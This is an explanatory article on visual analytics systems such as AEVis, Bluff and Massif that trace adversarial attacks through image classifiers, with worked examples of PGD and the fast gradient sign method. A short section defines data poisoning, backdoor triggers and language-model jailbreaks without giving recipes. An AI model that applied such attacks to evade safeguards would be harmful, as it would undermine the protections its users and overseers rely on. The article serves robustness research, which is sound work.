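# Interactive visual tools for inspecting attacks on deep learning systems and debugging models through their embeddings

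## Attacks, embeddings and visual analytics: the basic ideas

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "giant panda", through a long chain of simple calculations. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in those calculations. Anyone with the network can print every intermediate result, but there may be millions of them, and reading them gives very little insight. Visual analytics systems, one response to this problem, combine automatic analysis with linked interactive views, so that a selection in one view updates the others. Some show what happens inside a network when an attacker tampers with its input. Others draw the network's internal representations as a map, with similar inputs close together, on which a developer can look for clusters of errors.

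### One image through a small classifier

Both kinds of system display the same few quantities, which are easiest to understand by following a single image through a model. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) is a browser tool that lets students do this with a small image classifier. The classifier labels one of the tool's images, a photograph of a coffee cup, as "espresso".

The network receives the photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. It processes the grid in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights slides across the input. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath them, sums the products and adds a constant. This produces a new grid, with high values wherever the input matches the pattern in the weights. An activation function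 then transforms the values. A common one, ReLU, computes max(0, x), so every negative number becomes zero. Pooling layers shrink the grids along the way. At the end the network produces one raw score (a logit) per class, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The network predicts the class with the largest number, in this case "espresso".

This kind of pattern detector is called a *neuron*, and the grid of numbers it outputs for a given image is its *activation*. Some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position in the grid and call the whole grid a channel or feature map. Systems that inspect image classifiers usually treat the whole channel as one neuron, and may summarise its grid by the largest value in it. Neurons in early layers respond to edges, and later layers combine these responses to detect larger things, such as car headlights.

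An image's *embedding* at a given layer is the list of its activations there. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, an early survey of the field by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), describes embeddings geometrically, with each neuron as a dimension. A layer of 512 neurons, with one activation each, therefore places every image at a point in a 512-dimensional space. Images that the network processes in similar ways lie close together, and the points closest to a given image are its nearest neighbours. People can't see 512 dimensions, so tools use a projection to flatten the points into two or three, which loses some accuracy.

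### Putting names to neurons

An activation of 7.3 in neuron 412 can't be interpreted until someone works out what the neuron responds to. Tools usually offer two kinds of evidence for this. *Dataset examples* are the real images, or crops of them, from a large collection that activate the neuron most strongly. A *feature visualization* is an image that software synthesises to activate it.

The article *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains how to synthesize an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The process starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel should change to raise the neuron's activation, shifts all the pixels slightly that way, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces static full of fine patterns that excite the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. The article links these patterns to adversarial examples. This link is plausible, since both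 procedures change pixels by following the network's gradients (the directions of steepest change). Practitioners therefore add constraints, such as a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, or small random shifts and rotations before each step. These make the pictures far more legible, but part of what the viewer sees then comes from the constraint rather than the neuron.

Synthetic pictures and dataset examples can each correct a misreading of the other. For one neuron in GoogLeNet, the image classifier the article examines, a synthetic picture showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds to the top of a dog's head. Further synthetic pictures, generated to differ from one another, included some without eyes and pointed to fur texture instead. The dataset examples broadly supported this reading and included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture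 of dog fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, so no single label fits it.

Dataset examples also have weaknesses. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) notes that it is often unclear which part of a photograph activates the neuron, and the most informative image may not be in the dataset. Even so, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that people predicted neurons' responses better from real images (92% correct) than from synthetic ones (82%).

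### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Das, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Bluff*, whose system traces such attacks through a classifier, give a standard definition. Let x be the image, y its true class and M the model. The attacker looks for a change δ to the pixel values such that

M(x + δ) = t, with t ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

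Here t is the wrong class the attacker wants, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε, the *attack strength*, is the largest size allowed. In one example, x shows a giant panda and t is "armadillo". An attack with a chosen t is *targeted*. In an *untargeted* attack, the attacker accepts any wrong class, so the condition weakens to M(x + δ) ≠ y.

How much change a given ε allows depends on the norm used to measure it. The max norm, or L∞, is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 counts how many values changed. An attacker can therefore change a few pixels completely under an L0 limit, or every pixel slightly under a max-norm limit.

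Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker has the model's internals and can compute its gradients. A *black-box* attacker has to query the model from outside, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Such attacks often transfer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that models with different designs and training data frequently misclassify the same adversarial example. Knowing the model's internals still helps an attacker a good deal. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of small colour photographs to withstand attacks. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attackers and more than 64% against black-box ones.

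### Why tiny changes add up

It may seem odd that a change too faint to notice can alter the answer. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it with the simplest possible classifier, a linear score that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Put them on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the weights average 0.1 in size, some positive and some negative. The attacker may shift each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. Where the weight is positive the attacker raises the value, and where it is negative the attacker lowers it, so every shift pushes the score the same way. The total movement is

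3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 9.6.

In general, the score moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of input values. The change to each pixel stays tiny, but the total change in the score grows with n. If a two-class classifier uses this score and gives the right answer a probability of 99%, moving the score by 9.6 against that answer lowers the probability to below 1%.

The effect depends on the direction of the shifts. If their signs were random, they would mostly cancel. With every weight 0.1 in size, the typical net movement would be about 0.17, which is why ordinary camera noise seldom does harm. Goodfellow and colleagues chose the signs deliberately to attack a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a visible change that still leaves the digits readable. On GoogLeNet, a far larger network, they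 changed the label of a photograph with an ε of only 0.007.

They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. That claim has held up less well. A network of ReLU neurons is linear only within small regions of input space, with a bend wherever two regions meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that there are significantly more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for a linear score but only a rough guide to a deep network, where explaining an attack requires following it through the layers as well as looking at the weights.

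### Projected gradient descent

The bends also matter to the attacker. The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the network bends along the way, the gradient changes, and the original direction may no longer raise the loss.

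Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. After each step, it projects the image back into the allowed region. Under the max norm, this means moving any value more than ε from its original back to the limit. With ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a value that moves in the same direction every time reaches the limit at the fourth step and stays there. In a targeted attack, the steps lower the loss for the target class t. Attackers often start at a random point inside the region and may run the procedure several times.

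Mądry and colleagues tested the strength of PGD by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, and the researchers conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). The end points in these experiments lay far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, so a picture of one PGD run may show only one of a great many routes to a similar loss.

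### Attacks on training data and on language models

Adversarial examples target a model that has already been trained. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies them as evasion attacks and treats poisoning separately. In *data poisoning*, the attacker inserts or alters training examples to change what the model learns. Poisoning can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger the attacker has chosen. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might work normally until a sign carries a particular yellow sticker. Language models are also vulnerable to the *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. A jailbreak need not be a small change to an existing input, so the ε in the definition above has no obvious counterpart for jailbreaks.

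### What linked views add to an accuracy figure

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and all 50 errors fall among the 100 photographs that show night scenes. The model labels only half of the night scenes correctly but every other photograph correctly, a difference hidden by the overall accuracy of 95%. A group of inputs that share a property, like the night scenes, is called a *slice*. Developers can easily measure the error on a slice once somebody has thought of checking it. A display can help them with the harder task of finding which slices to check.

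Hohman and colleagues describe a model that estimated population from satellite images. When its developers mapped the errors, three areas stood out: an army base, a national laboratory and Walt Disney World. All three have many buildings but no registered residents. The model had detected signs of human activity well enough, but in these places the activity did not match the official population count, which a list of average errors would not have suggested.

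Linked views extend this from one picture to several. In Blocks, another system in the same survey, one view is a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model mistakes each class for each other class. Sorting the table revealed that errors often follow a hierarchy of related classes. When the analyst clicks part of the table, a second view shows sample images from it. *CNN Explainer* also moves from overview to detail. It opens with the whole network, showing each neuron as a small heatmap. Clicking a neuron shows the grids that feed into it, and a further click shows the multiplication for a single patch of the image.

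An analyst who looks at thousands of neurons or clusters will find some that seem meaningful, so any pattern they see in a visualization is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### From Adversarial-Playground to tools for language models

Researchers were visualizing neural networks well before the current boom, but Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made the practice popular in 2013, when they mapped a network's learned features back to pixels and used the results to improve the model. For attacks, the starting point is *Adversarial-Playground*, which Norton and Qi (2017) believed to be the first visualization platform to show how adversarial examples arise and mislead a network. The user picks a handwritten digit, an attack, a strength on a slider and, where the attack needs one, a target class. The web page then shows the original and altered digits, each above a bar chart of the classifier's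 scores. Much of the engineering aimed to make the tool faster, because a slow tool discourages experiment. Drawing the images in the browser instead of on the server cut the response time from 4.8 seconds to 3.3, and a shortcut in one attack cut its running time by over a third with about the same success rate.

*Adversarial-Playground* displays only the input and the output, while AEVis and *Bluff* show the layers in between. Meanwhile, the field grew quickly. In *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023) counted 143 papers from 2016 to 2022, 81 of them specific to deep learning, and sorted their aims into understanding, diagnosing and refining models.

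Most of this work focuses on a model's outputs rather than its internal mechanisms. *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 papers from 2010 to 2024 and found that 94% visualise outputs. Papers on internal mechanisms receive a disproportionately large share of citations, but they have made up a smaller share of papers in recent years. The survey used language models for much of the sorting and covers only one family of visualization conferences, so the drop may partly mean that such work now appears elsewhere.

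*ReTrace* (Felder and Miller, 2025) turns a language model's long written reasoning into an interactive timeline. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a web application that uses a second model to explain technical charts about a language model in plain language. For debugging, *VibE* (2025) uses embeddings from CLIP, a general model of images and text, to find and summarise groups of errors.

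*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the old problem of naming neurons on a larger scale. Here, the things to be named are *features*, which an auxiliary network (a sparse autoencoder) extracts from a language model's activations. Ideally, each feature represents one concept. The case study had 16,384 features, too many to label by hand, so language models write the labels from passages of text that activate each feature, and language models also grade the labels. *DECODE* shows an expert where three label-writers and three grading methods disagree, and helps the expert decide whether the problem is with the label or the feature itself.

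These systems have a wide range of users. Hohman and colleagues distinguish developers who build models, users with some technical background who apply existing ones, and non-experts who want to learn. *CNN Explainer* is meant for non-experts, *Adversarial-Playground* for both beginners and security specialists, and *DECODE* for researchers who already know how sparse autoencoders go wrong. Few of the tools for developers were widely used by 2018. The best known was TensorBoard, which came with Google's TensorFlow software and mainly displayed line charts of accuracy and loss.

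## Tracing an attack through the layers of an image classifier

The systems AEVis, Massif and Bluff trace an attack from a classifier's input to its output. Each identifies the neurons and connections that matter most for a prediction, called an *activation pathway*. It does this for both ordinary and attacked images, so that an analyst can see where their pathways diverge. The systems differ in how they measure a neuron's importance, and their findings depend heavily on that choice.

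*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes AEVis, a visual tool developed with two experts from the team that had won both attack competitions at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. One expert wanted to know whether an attacked image diverges from the original at a few critical layers or gradually across the network. Checking this by hand was tedious because the experts did not know which layer of an unfamiliar network to examine first.

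### The ball in the sheepdog photograph

As a shortcut, the experts usually treated the most active neurons as the important ones. Liu and colleagues tried this on a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog and a ball, using ResNet101, a 101-layer image classifier. The most active feature map responded to the ball, and the second most active was one that responds to dogs' heads.

A high activation means that a pattern is clearly present in the image, but the network may not rely on it to reach the answer "sheepdog", because later layers may give it no weight or count it towards another class. AEVis therefore ranks feature maps by their estimated contribution to the prediction. On the same photograph, none of its top five maps responded to the ball. Four responded to ears, heads and similar features, but the researchers couldn't tell at first what the fifth detected. They covered patches of various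 images, 8 × 8 pixels at a time, and recorded how much each patch changed the map's activation. The map responded to white stripes with dark edges. When they loaded more photographs of the breed, they noticed a white strip between the dog's dark eyes, which they had overlooked in the original picture.

### How AEVis extracts a pathway

AEVis defines the pathway as the smallest set of neurons that preserves the prediction. Let p(x) be the network's prediction for image x, and p(x; S) its prediction when only the neurons in the set S contribute. The system looks for the S that minimises

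(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|².

The first term grows when the reduced network's prediction differs from the full network's. The second grows with the number of neurons in S, and λ sets the balance between the two. Solving this problem exactly is infeasible for a large network because the number of possible subsets doubles with every neuron added. Liu and colleagues make the problem manageable in four steps.

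AEVis first splits the problem by layer. It selects the critical neurons in each layer while leaving every other layer intact, then combines the selections. This saves a great deal of computation, but the network is not guaranteed to make the same prediction when it runs on all the selections at once.

Next, they select whole feature maps instead of single grid positions. A layer can have more than a million positions but at most a few thousand maps, and all positions in one map detect the same pattern.

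In the third step, AEVis lets the number z_j for each map j take any value from 0 to 1, rather than only 1 for a selected map and 0 for any other. This allows it to use standard methods for continuous problems.

Finally, it estimates the change in the prediction instead of running the network again for every candidate. For each map it multiplies the activation at each position by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that activation, and adds up the products. The result, q_j, is a first-order estimate of how much the prediction would fall without the map. The total loss is then roughly

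p(x) − p(x; z) ≈ Σ (1 − z_j) q_j,

and the network has to compute its gradients only once.

Take a layer of three feature maps with q = (0.6, 0.3, 0), which add up to 0.9. AEVis sets λ to 0.1 divided by the square of the number of maps, here 0.1/9, or about 0.011. It has to minimise

(0.9 − 0.6z₁ − 0.3z₂)² + 0.011(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²).

The third map's score, z₃, appears only in the penalty, so its best value is 0. The first map contributes so much that z₁ rises to its limit of 1. That leaves (0.3 − 0.3z₂)² + 0.011z₂², which is smallest at z₂ = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.011), or about 0.89. The solution is z ≈ (1, 0.89, 0). The third map could be the most active in the layer, like the one that detected the ball, and still score zero, because its activation doesn't affect the prediction.

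The paper's mathematics is inconsistent here. The objective after the third step penalises (Σz)², the square of the sum, while the final formula penalises Σz², the sum of the squares. The difference hardly matters in the example, where the first version would lower z₂ from 0.89 to 0.78, but it matters more in a big layer. If all of 1,000 maps are selected, the penalty is 0.1 under the first version and only 0.0001 under the second, so the final formula does very little to keep the pathway small.

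The first-order estimate can also be inaccurate, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and removing a feature map is a large one, over which the gradient of a ReLU network can change. If the prediction is a probability already close to 1, the gradients can be almost zero even for maps that are essential to it. AEVis is better than a ranking by activation at leaving out balls, but its z values are estimates of importance that nobody has confirmed by removing the maps.

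### How a panda became a monkey

AEVis displays the result at three levels. The network appears as a flowchart of layers, with dots that show how similar the two pathways' activations are in each layer. When the analyst opens a layer, its feature maps appear in boxes, grouped by whether they belong to both pathways or only one. Opening a feature map shows a heatmap of where in the image it was active.

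In the main case study, one of the experts used 1,000 photographs from the 2017 competition and his own team's untargeted white-box attack. Liu and colleagues report that ResNet101 correctly labelled 96.3% of the originals and 0.9% of the attacked versions. The expert chose a photograph of a panda's head that the network labelled a guenon monkey after the attack. A single photograph can give an unrepresentative pathway. For example, one that shows only a face will not involve the map for a panda's body. He therefore added ten more pandas that the attack had also turned into guenons, which gave him 11 pairs of original and attacked images.

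The similarity between the two pathways stayed at almost 1.0 in the early layers. It then dropped sharply at one layer, the *point of divergence*, and kept falling to about 0 near the output. For these images, the answer to the expert's question was therefore a bit of both, with a clear split at one layer and a widening gap after it.

He opened that layer and looked for the feature map whose activation had fallen most. It responded to black patches that resemble a panda's ear, and was active in the originals but not in the attacked images. In the next layer, a map for panda faces showed a similar loss, as did another in the layer with the highest-level features. To find out why the classifier answered "monkey", he compared the attacked panda with ordinary guenon photographs. A map for monkey faces was active in the top right corner of the panda picture, where he found a dark strip with a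 lighter strip on each side, much like a guenon's face.

The second expert tried the same attacked panda on VGG-16, an older network that the attack had not used. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 22.4% on the attacked images, and it labelled this one a beagle with a score of only 0.46. The display showed no clear layer where the panda's pathway joined that of ordinary beagles, so the expert chose a layer from experience. A map for the beagle's black nose had responded to the panda's black ear, so the explanation for this picture differed between networks.

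These accounts are plausible, but they come from a favourable setting. The expert had helped design the tool, and every panda he added had ended up in the same wrong class. Large differences in the late layers are also unavoidable when the network's two predictions differ, so a search for them there will always succeed. The missing ear is a good hypothesis about the cause. It could be tested by copying the ear map's original activations into the attacked run and checking whether the prediction returns to "panda".

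### Two equally good pathways for one deer

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended AEVis in a second paper, also called *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, because an image can have several equally good pathways, which caused a problem for the original extraction method. They trained a six-layer network on small colour photographs and extracted two pathways for the same picture of a deer, with nearly the same objective value. Two feature maps both detected a deer's head, and each pathway contained a different one. If this happens with an original image and its attacked version, the display shows a divergence at a point where the network is doing much the same thing for both.

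The new version adds a term that penalises the distance between pathways. It extracts one pathway first, usually that of the attacked image, and then extracts the others with a preference for maps already chosen. This removes much of the arbitrariness. However, the pathways now look alike partly because the method favours shared maps, and the researchers set the weight that controls how strongly it does so.

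The new display draws pathways as curves that run through the network like rivers. The attacked image's curve lies between those of the original image and an ordinary image of the wrong class, and the distances show which it is closer to in each layer. Analysts can also select a region of a feature map, such as the area around an ear, and find the earlier maps that contributed most to it. The default method takes about five seconds. The first-order estimate from 2018 takes less than one second and is still available as an option, but Cao and colleagues describe it as less accurate.

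One of the original experts used the new version to re-examine the panda. He traced the missing ear to an early feature map that detects boundaries between black and white. The map had detected the outline of the ear in the original photograph but not in the attacked one, and it also contributed most to the failed detections he examined in two deeper layers. The explanation of the monkey also changed. The dark strip with lighter sides, which had seemed to explain everything in 2018, was also in the unattacked photograph, where the network had not detected a monkey's face. Further tracing led to a map that detects animals' eyes. The attack had produced a small false eye in the top right corner, which together with the strip gave the layout of a face.

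The second explanation is better because it identifies something the attack changed. But the first had also satisfied the expert who found it, which is a reason to be cautious about any explanation based on one person's reading of heatmaps. A third version of the tool might well have led him to a third explanation.

Cao and colleagues also measured how often the pathways part and merge as they did for the panda. They attacked ten photographs from each of 100 classes and compared every successfully attacked image with ordinary images of the class it ended up in. To meet their criterion, the attacked image must move away from its original and towards the wrong class without interruption over the last eight layers. This happened in about 4% of cases for the most similar ordinary image (a score of 0.042). For the five most similar, the average was 0.209 out of five, also about 4%. An earlier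 extraction method scored only 0.011 and 0.123. The test is strict because one small reversal is enough to fail it, and a failure does not mean that the pathways never diverged. Still, most attacks don't show the clean pattern that makes the panda example persuasive.

### Massif and Bluff: from a few images to a whole class

AEVis compares between a few and a few dozen images, so its explanations may not hold for other images of the same class. *Massif* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) summarises whole sets of images. It builds one graph of highly active neurons and influential connections for ordinary images of a class and another for attacked images, then merges the two. (Here again, a neuron is a whole feature map.) *Suppressed* neurons are active only for ordinary images, *emphasized* neurons only for attacked images, and *shared* neurons for both. Within each group, Massif arranges neurons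 by how strong an attack must be to change them.

In the paper's demonstration, an imaginary user studies why InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) labels attacked images of pandas as armadillos. In one late layer she finds three emphasized neurons, for scales, baskets and bumpy textures, all of which could look like armadillo skin. She traces the "bumpy texture" neuron back to four neurons in the previous layer. One is a shared neuron for black circles, and the others are emphasized neurons for spider legs, granular textures and the face of a white, hairy dog. The scenario shows clearly how the interface works, but no one made the discovery independently or tested it.

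*Bluff*, from the same group, turned this into a finished system that also compares attacks of different strengths. It can summarise more than 900 attacked images of a single class. For each image, Das and colleagues take the largest value in a neuron's activation grid. The neuron's importance for a set of images is the median of these values. If five panda photographs give values of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 40, the importance is 3, whereas the one unusual photograph would raise the mean to 10.4.

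Bluff also scores the connections between neurons. It takes the activation grid of a neuron in one layer, applies the weights that link it to a neuron in the next, and records the largest resulting value. The median of these values over all images is the connection's *influence*. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, a connection with only negative weights can never produce a value above zero, so it ends up at the bottom of the ranking. The graph therefore shows which neurons increase the next one's activation but not which ones reduce it, even though an attack could work by strengthening the neurons that reduce it.

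To keep the graph readable, Bluff retains the ten most important neurons per layer for ordinary images of the original class, ten for the target class, and five for successfully attacked images at each attack strength. It then assigns each neuron one of four roles, depending on whether the neuron is important only for the original class, only for the target class, for both classes, or only for attacked images. Users can also highlight the neurons that the attack changes most. If a neuron's importance is 3 for ordinary panda images and 8 for attacked panda images, the attack *excites* it by 5. If its importance falls, the attack *inhibits* it.

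In one example, PGD makes InceptionV1 label diamondback rattlesnakes as vine snakes. Some of the neurons the attack excites have an obvious connection to vine snakes, such as those that respond to snake-like shapes and green leaves. Others respond to blue things, such as blue birds, although vine snakes are green. Das and colleagues interpret the blue neurons as an indirect route to the vine-snake neurons, and suggest that a defence could block this route.

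That may be right, but Bluff measures importance by activation alone, the approach that ranked the ball first in the sheepdog photograph. Taking the median over several hundred pictures keeps a ball in one of them from affecting the summary, but it doesn't help with things that regularly appear with a class. If most panda photographs contain bamboo, a bamboo neuron will rank high whether or not the network uses it to recognise pandas. Unlike Bluff, AEVis estimates each neuron's effect on the prediction, but it covers far fewer images.

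### Do weak attacks work through unrelated features?

Das and colleagues used Bluff to compare a weak attack with a strong one. For the snakes, they set ε to 0.1 and 0.5, measured by the L2 norm, and displayed the 30% most activated neurons in each layer. They then counted the attack-only neurons, which are important for attacked images but for neither class. They found the same tendency in two other pairs of classes.

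| Original class → target class | Attack-only neurons, weaker attack | Attack-only neurons, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback → vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance → street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Giant panda → armadillo | 29 | 8 |

In the snake example, the attack-only neurons responded to things like spider legs, blue birds and car hoods. Das and colleagues concluded that weak attacks succeed by exploiting many unrelated features, a strategy they call "death by a thousand cuts".

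The difference is large and in the same direction in all three pairs, so it probably isn't chance. But the two columns also cover different images, because Bluff summarises each strength over the images that the attack changed successfully at that strength. An attack at 0.1 will usually succeed on fewer images than one at 0.5, and those it does change were probably already close to the edge of their class. For example, a diamondback half hidden by a car may activate a car-hood neuron without any attack. The weak column might therefore contain more odd neurons because its images are unusual. A small set of images also gives a less stable median, which makes it easier for unusual neurons to enter the top five.

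The definition of the groups adds to the problem, because the attack-only group excludes any neuron that counts as important for either class. If a strong attack makes the snakes look to the network much like ordinary vine snakes, it will activate many neurons, but most of them will belong to the target class, so the attack-only count will be low. The fall from 28 to 9 is therefore compatible with a strong attack that uses as many neurons as the weak one, or more. The cut-offs also affect the counts, since a neuron ranked eleventh for diamondbacks counts as unimportant to them even if it is nearly as active as the tenth.

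A fairer comparison would take the images that the weak attack changes and measure them with no attack, with the weak attack and with the strong one. If the spider-leg and car-hood neurons were already active before the attack, their activity would be due to the photographs. If they became active only at 0.1, the original conclusion would look much stronger. Others could run this check because Das and colleagues have published Bluff's code and data, including the scripts that create the attacked images and compute importance and influence. The check would not show whether the unrelated neurons help to change the answer or merely become active along the way. Finding out requires switching them off, a feature the group planned to add to Bluff.

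More recent work makes part of the claim plausible. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called *superposition*. The features then cannot all have independent directions, so changing one affects others. For example, if a two-dimensional layer represents three features with directions 120 degrees apart, raising the first by 1 lowers the measured value of each of the others by 0.5, even if the features are unrelated. An attacker can use this overlap to change a class score through features that seem irrelevant to that class.

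Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on image classifiers they had trained with a narrow layer just before the output. When a PGD attack changed the prediction from "truck" to "car", it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The researchers predicted such side effects from the overlaps between the class directions in the final layer. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when ten classes shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten. The narrow network was only 58.7% accurate, against 89.3% for the wide one, so the strongest correlation came from the least realistic model. But strong regularisation during training, which makes a network use fewer of its dimensions, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer.

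*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also concludes, from experiments on toy models and the image classifier ResNet18, that overlapping features are at least one cause of adversarial examples. The ResNet18 experiments could test the link in only one direction because there was no way to control superposition in a real network.

So Das and colleagues have some support for the idea that attacks can work through apparently unrelated features, but not for the contrast between weak and strong attacks. Stevinson and colleagues found that a narrower layer strengthened the effect at every attack strength they tried, and their account of it is not specific to weak attacks. They also studied the final layer, where the meaning of each direction is known, and mostly left the intermediate layers, which Bluff displays, to future work.

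### Tracing in vision transformers

AEVis, Massif and Bluff all analyse convolutional networks. Many newer image models are *vision transformers*, which cut an image into patches and use *attention* to pass information between them. These models don't have the kind of feature maps that Bluff displays, so analysts need to trace other units, such as the individual attention heads, which control what information moves between patches, and the processing blocks that follow them.

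Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, trace the connections between these parts with a method called Vi-CD. For each photograph, they prepare a second version in which software has replaced the object with a plausible background. They then go through the connections one at a time, replacing the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the second version. If the score for the correct class hardly changes, they leave the connection out. The connections that remain form a *circuit*. In one standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections preserved nearly all of the accuracy on their class. Unlike AEVis, which adds up separate estimates for each layer, Vi-CD checks the circuit by running the model on it.

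Żukowska and colleagues also applied the method to *typographic attacks*, in which somebody adds a written word to an image so that the model names the word instead of the object. They extracted circuits for 13 such words in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and weakened the attack's typical signal within them. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. Text around the border of an image was harder to deal with, and defending against it lowered clean accuracy from 57.1% to 49.9%. Even so, this is better causal evidence than AEVis or Bluff provides, because the researchers changed the pathway and the attack mostly stopped working.

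The deer problem also occurs in the new models. When Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for the same class from different samples of images, two circuits typically shared 60% to 80% of their combined connections. They attribute the differences to redundancy in the model and suggest that a search finds one of several plausible circuits. Tampering can also make a traced circuit misleading. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) showed on two convolutional networks that someone who can modify a model can manipulate the circuits analysts see in it.

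Typographic attacks, however, are plainly visible, unlike the faint pixel changes that AEVis and Bluff were built to explain. The closest counterpart for transformers so far, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), uses blur and noise. It compared clean and corrupted photographs layer by layer, applying the model's final classifier to each intermediate layer to see what the prediction would be at that point. After further training on heavily blurred images, the model's accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3%, and the correct answer emerged in an earlier layer. Although the title says "adversarial", the corruptions were not designed to fool the model. Gao and colleagues describe the inner workings of vision models as understudied in relation to robustness.

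Researchers have also begun to trace pathways in models that combine images with language, using methods from work on language models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for ordinary inputs. These newer methods are automatic rather than interactive, and none yet lets an analyst follow a PGD attack through a vision transformer layer by layer, as the expert did with the panda in ResNet101.

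## Ranking neurons and image regions by how much an attack changes them

AEVis and Bluff show only a small part of a network, and their selection rules determine which part an analyst sees. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of this problem by looking at a single layer. Its system ranks every neuron in the last convolutional layer, 512 in the main example, by vulnerability to an attack, but does not trace pathways.

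They chose this layer partly because its neurons respond to things people can name, such as a cat's face. The layer is also close to the output. A pooling layer reduces each neuron's grid to one number, and a final dense layer multiplies that number by a separate weight for each class. These products add up to the class's raw score. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.7 for "car" adds exactly 1.4 to the car score, whereas AEVis must estimate the contributions of earlier neurons from gradients.

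### Pasting in the attack piece by piece

The first measure starts from the image. Suppose the network labels a clean photograph "cat" and the attacked version "dog". The system copies a small square from the attacked image into the same place in the clean one and runs the network again. It records the *fall* in the true class's probability (clean minus new) and the *rise* in the false class's probability (new minus clean). The printed algorithm reverses both subtractions, but its comments show the intended order. If a square from the cat's face changes "cat" from 0.95 to 0.80 and "dog" from 0.03 to 0.17, the fall is 0.15 and the rise is 0.14.

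Repeating this across the image produces two *vulnerability maps*, one showing decreases and the other showing increases. By default, the display highlights the top 20% of pixels in each.

The system then looks for neurons that are active in the highlighted regions. It enlarges a neuron's activation grid to cover the image and shows only the parts of the image where the activation is above a threshold. Li and colleagues call the visible part the neuron's *receptive field*, although the term more often means every pixel that could affect the neuron. The outlines are rough because each value in the grid covers a block of pixels, about nine pixels wide in their illustration, where a 14 × 14 grid stretches over 120 × 120 pixels.

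A neuron's rank depends on the overlap between its receptive field and the vulnerable region, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the field has 100 pixels, the vulnerable region has 200, and they share 60, the score is 60/240, or 0.25.

Because the system pastes in one square at a time, it can miss effects that depend on several regions together. Suppose a two-class network's raw score for "cat" is 5 points higher than for the other class, which gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%. An attack shifts the difference by 10 points toward the other class, spread evenly over 16 squares. Pasting in one square shifts it by only 0.625 points and lowers the probability of "cat" to 98.8%. Each square seems to matter little, although together they reverse the answer, and the map will still highlight a top 20% based on tiny differences. One of the two outside experts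 who commented on the system raised this problem. Li and colleagues suggest pasting in random combinations of squares, which would help but take longer. A single map for a 32 × 32 image already requires 1,024 runs of the network, or about three seconds on an ordinary processor.

The overlap score also measures only location. A neuron can be active over a vulnerable region and still respond to the attacked image exactly as it did to the clean one.

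### The gap between two bands

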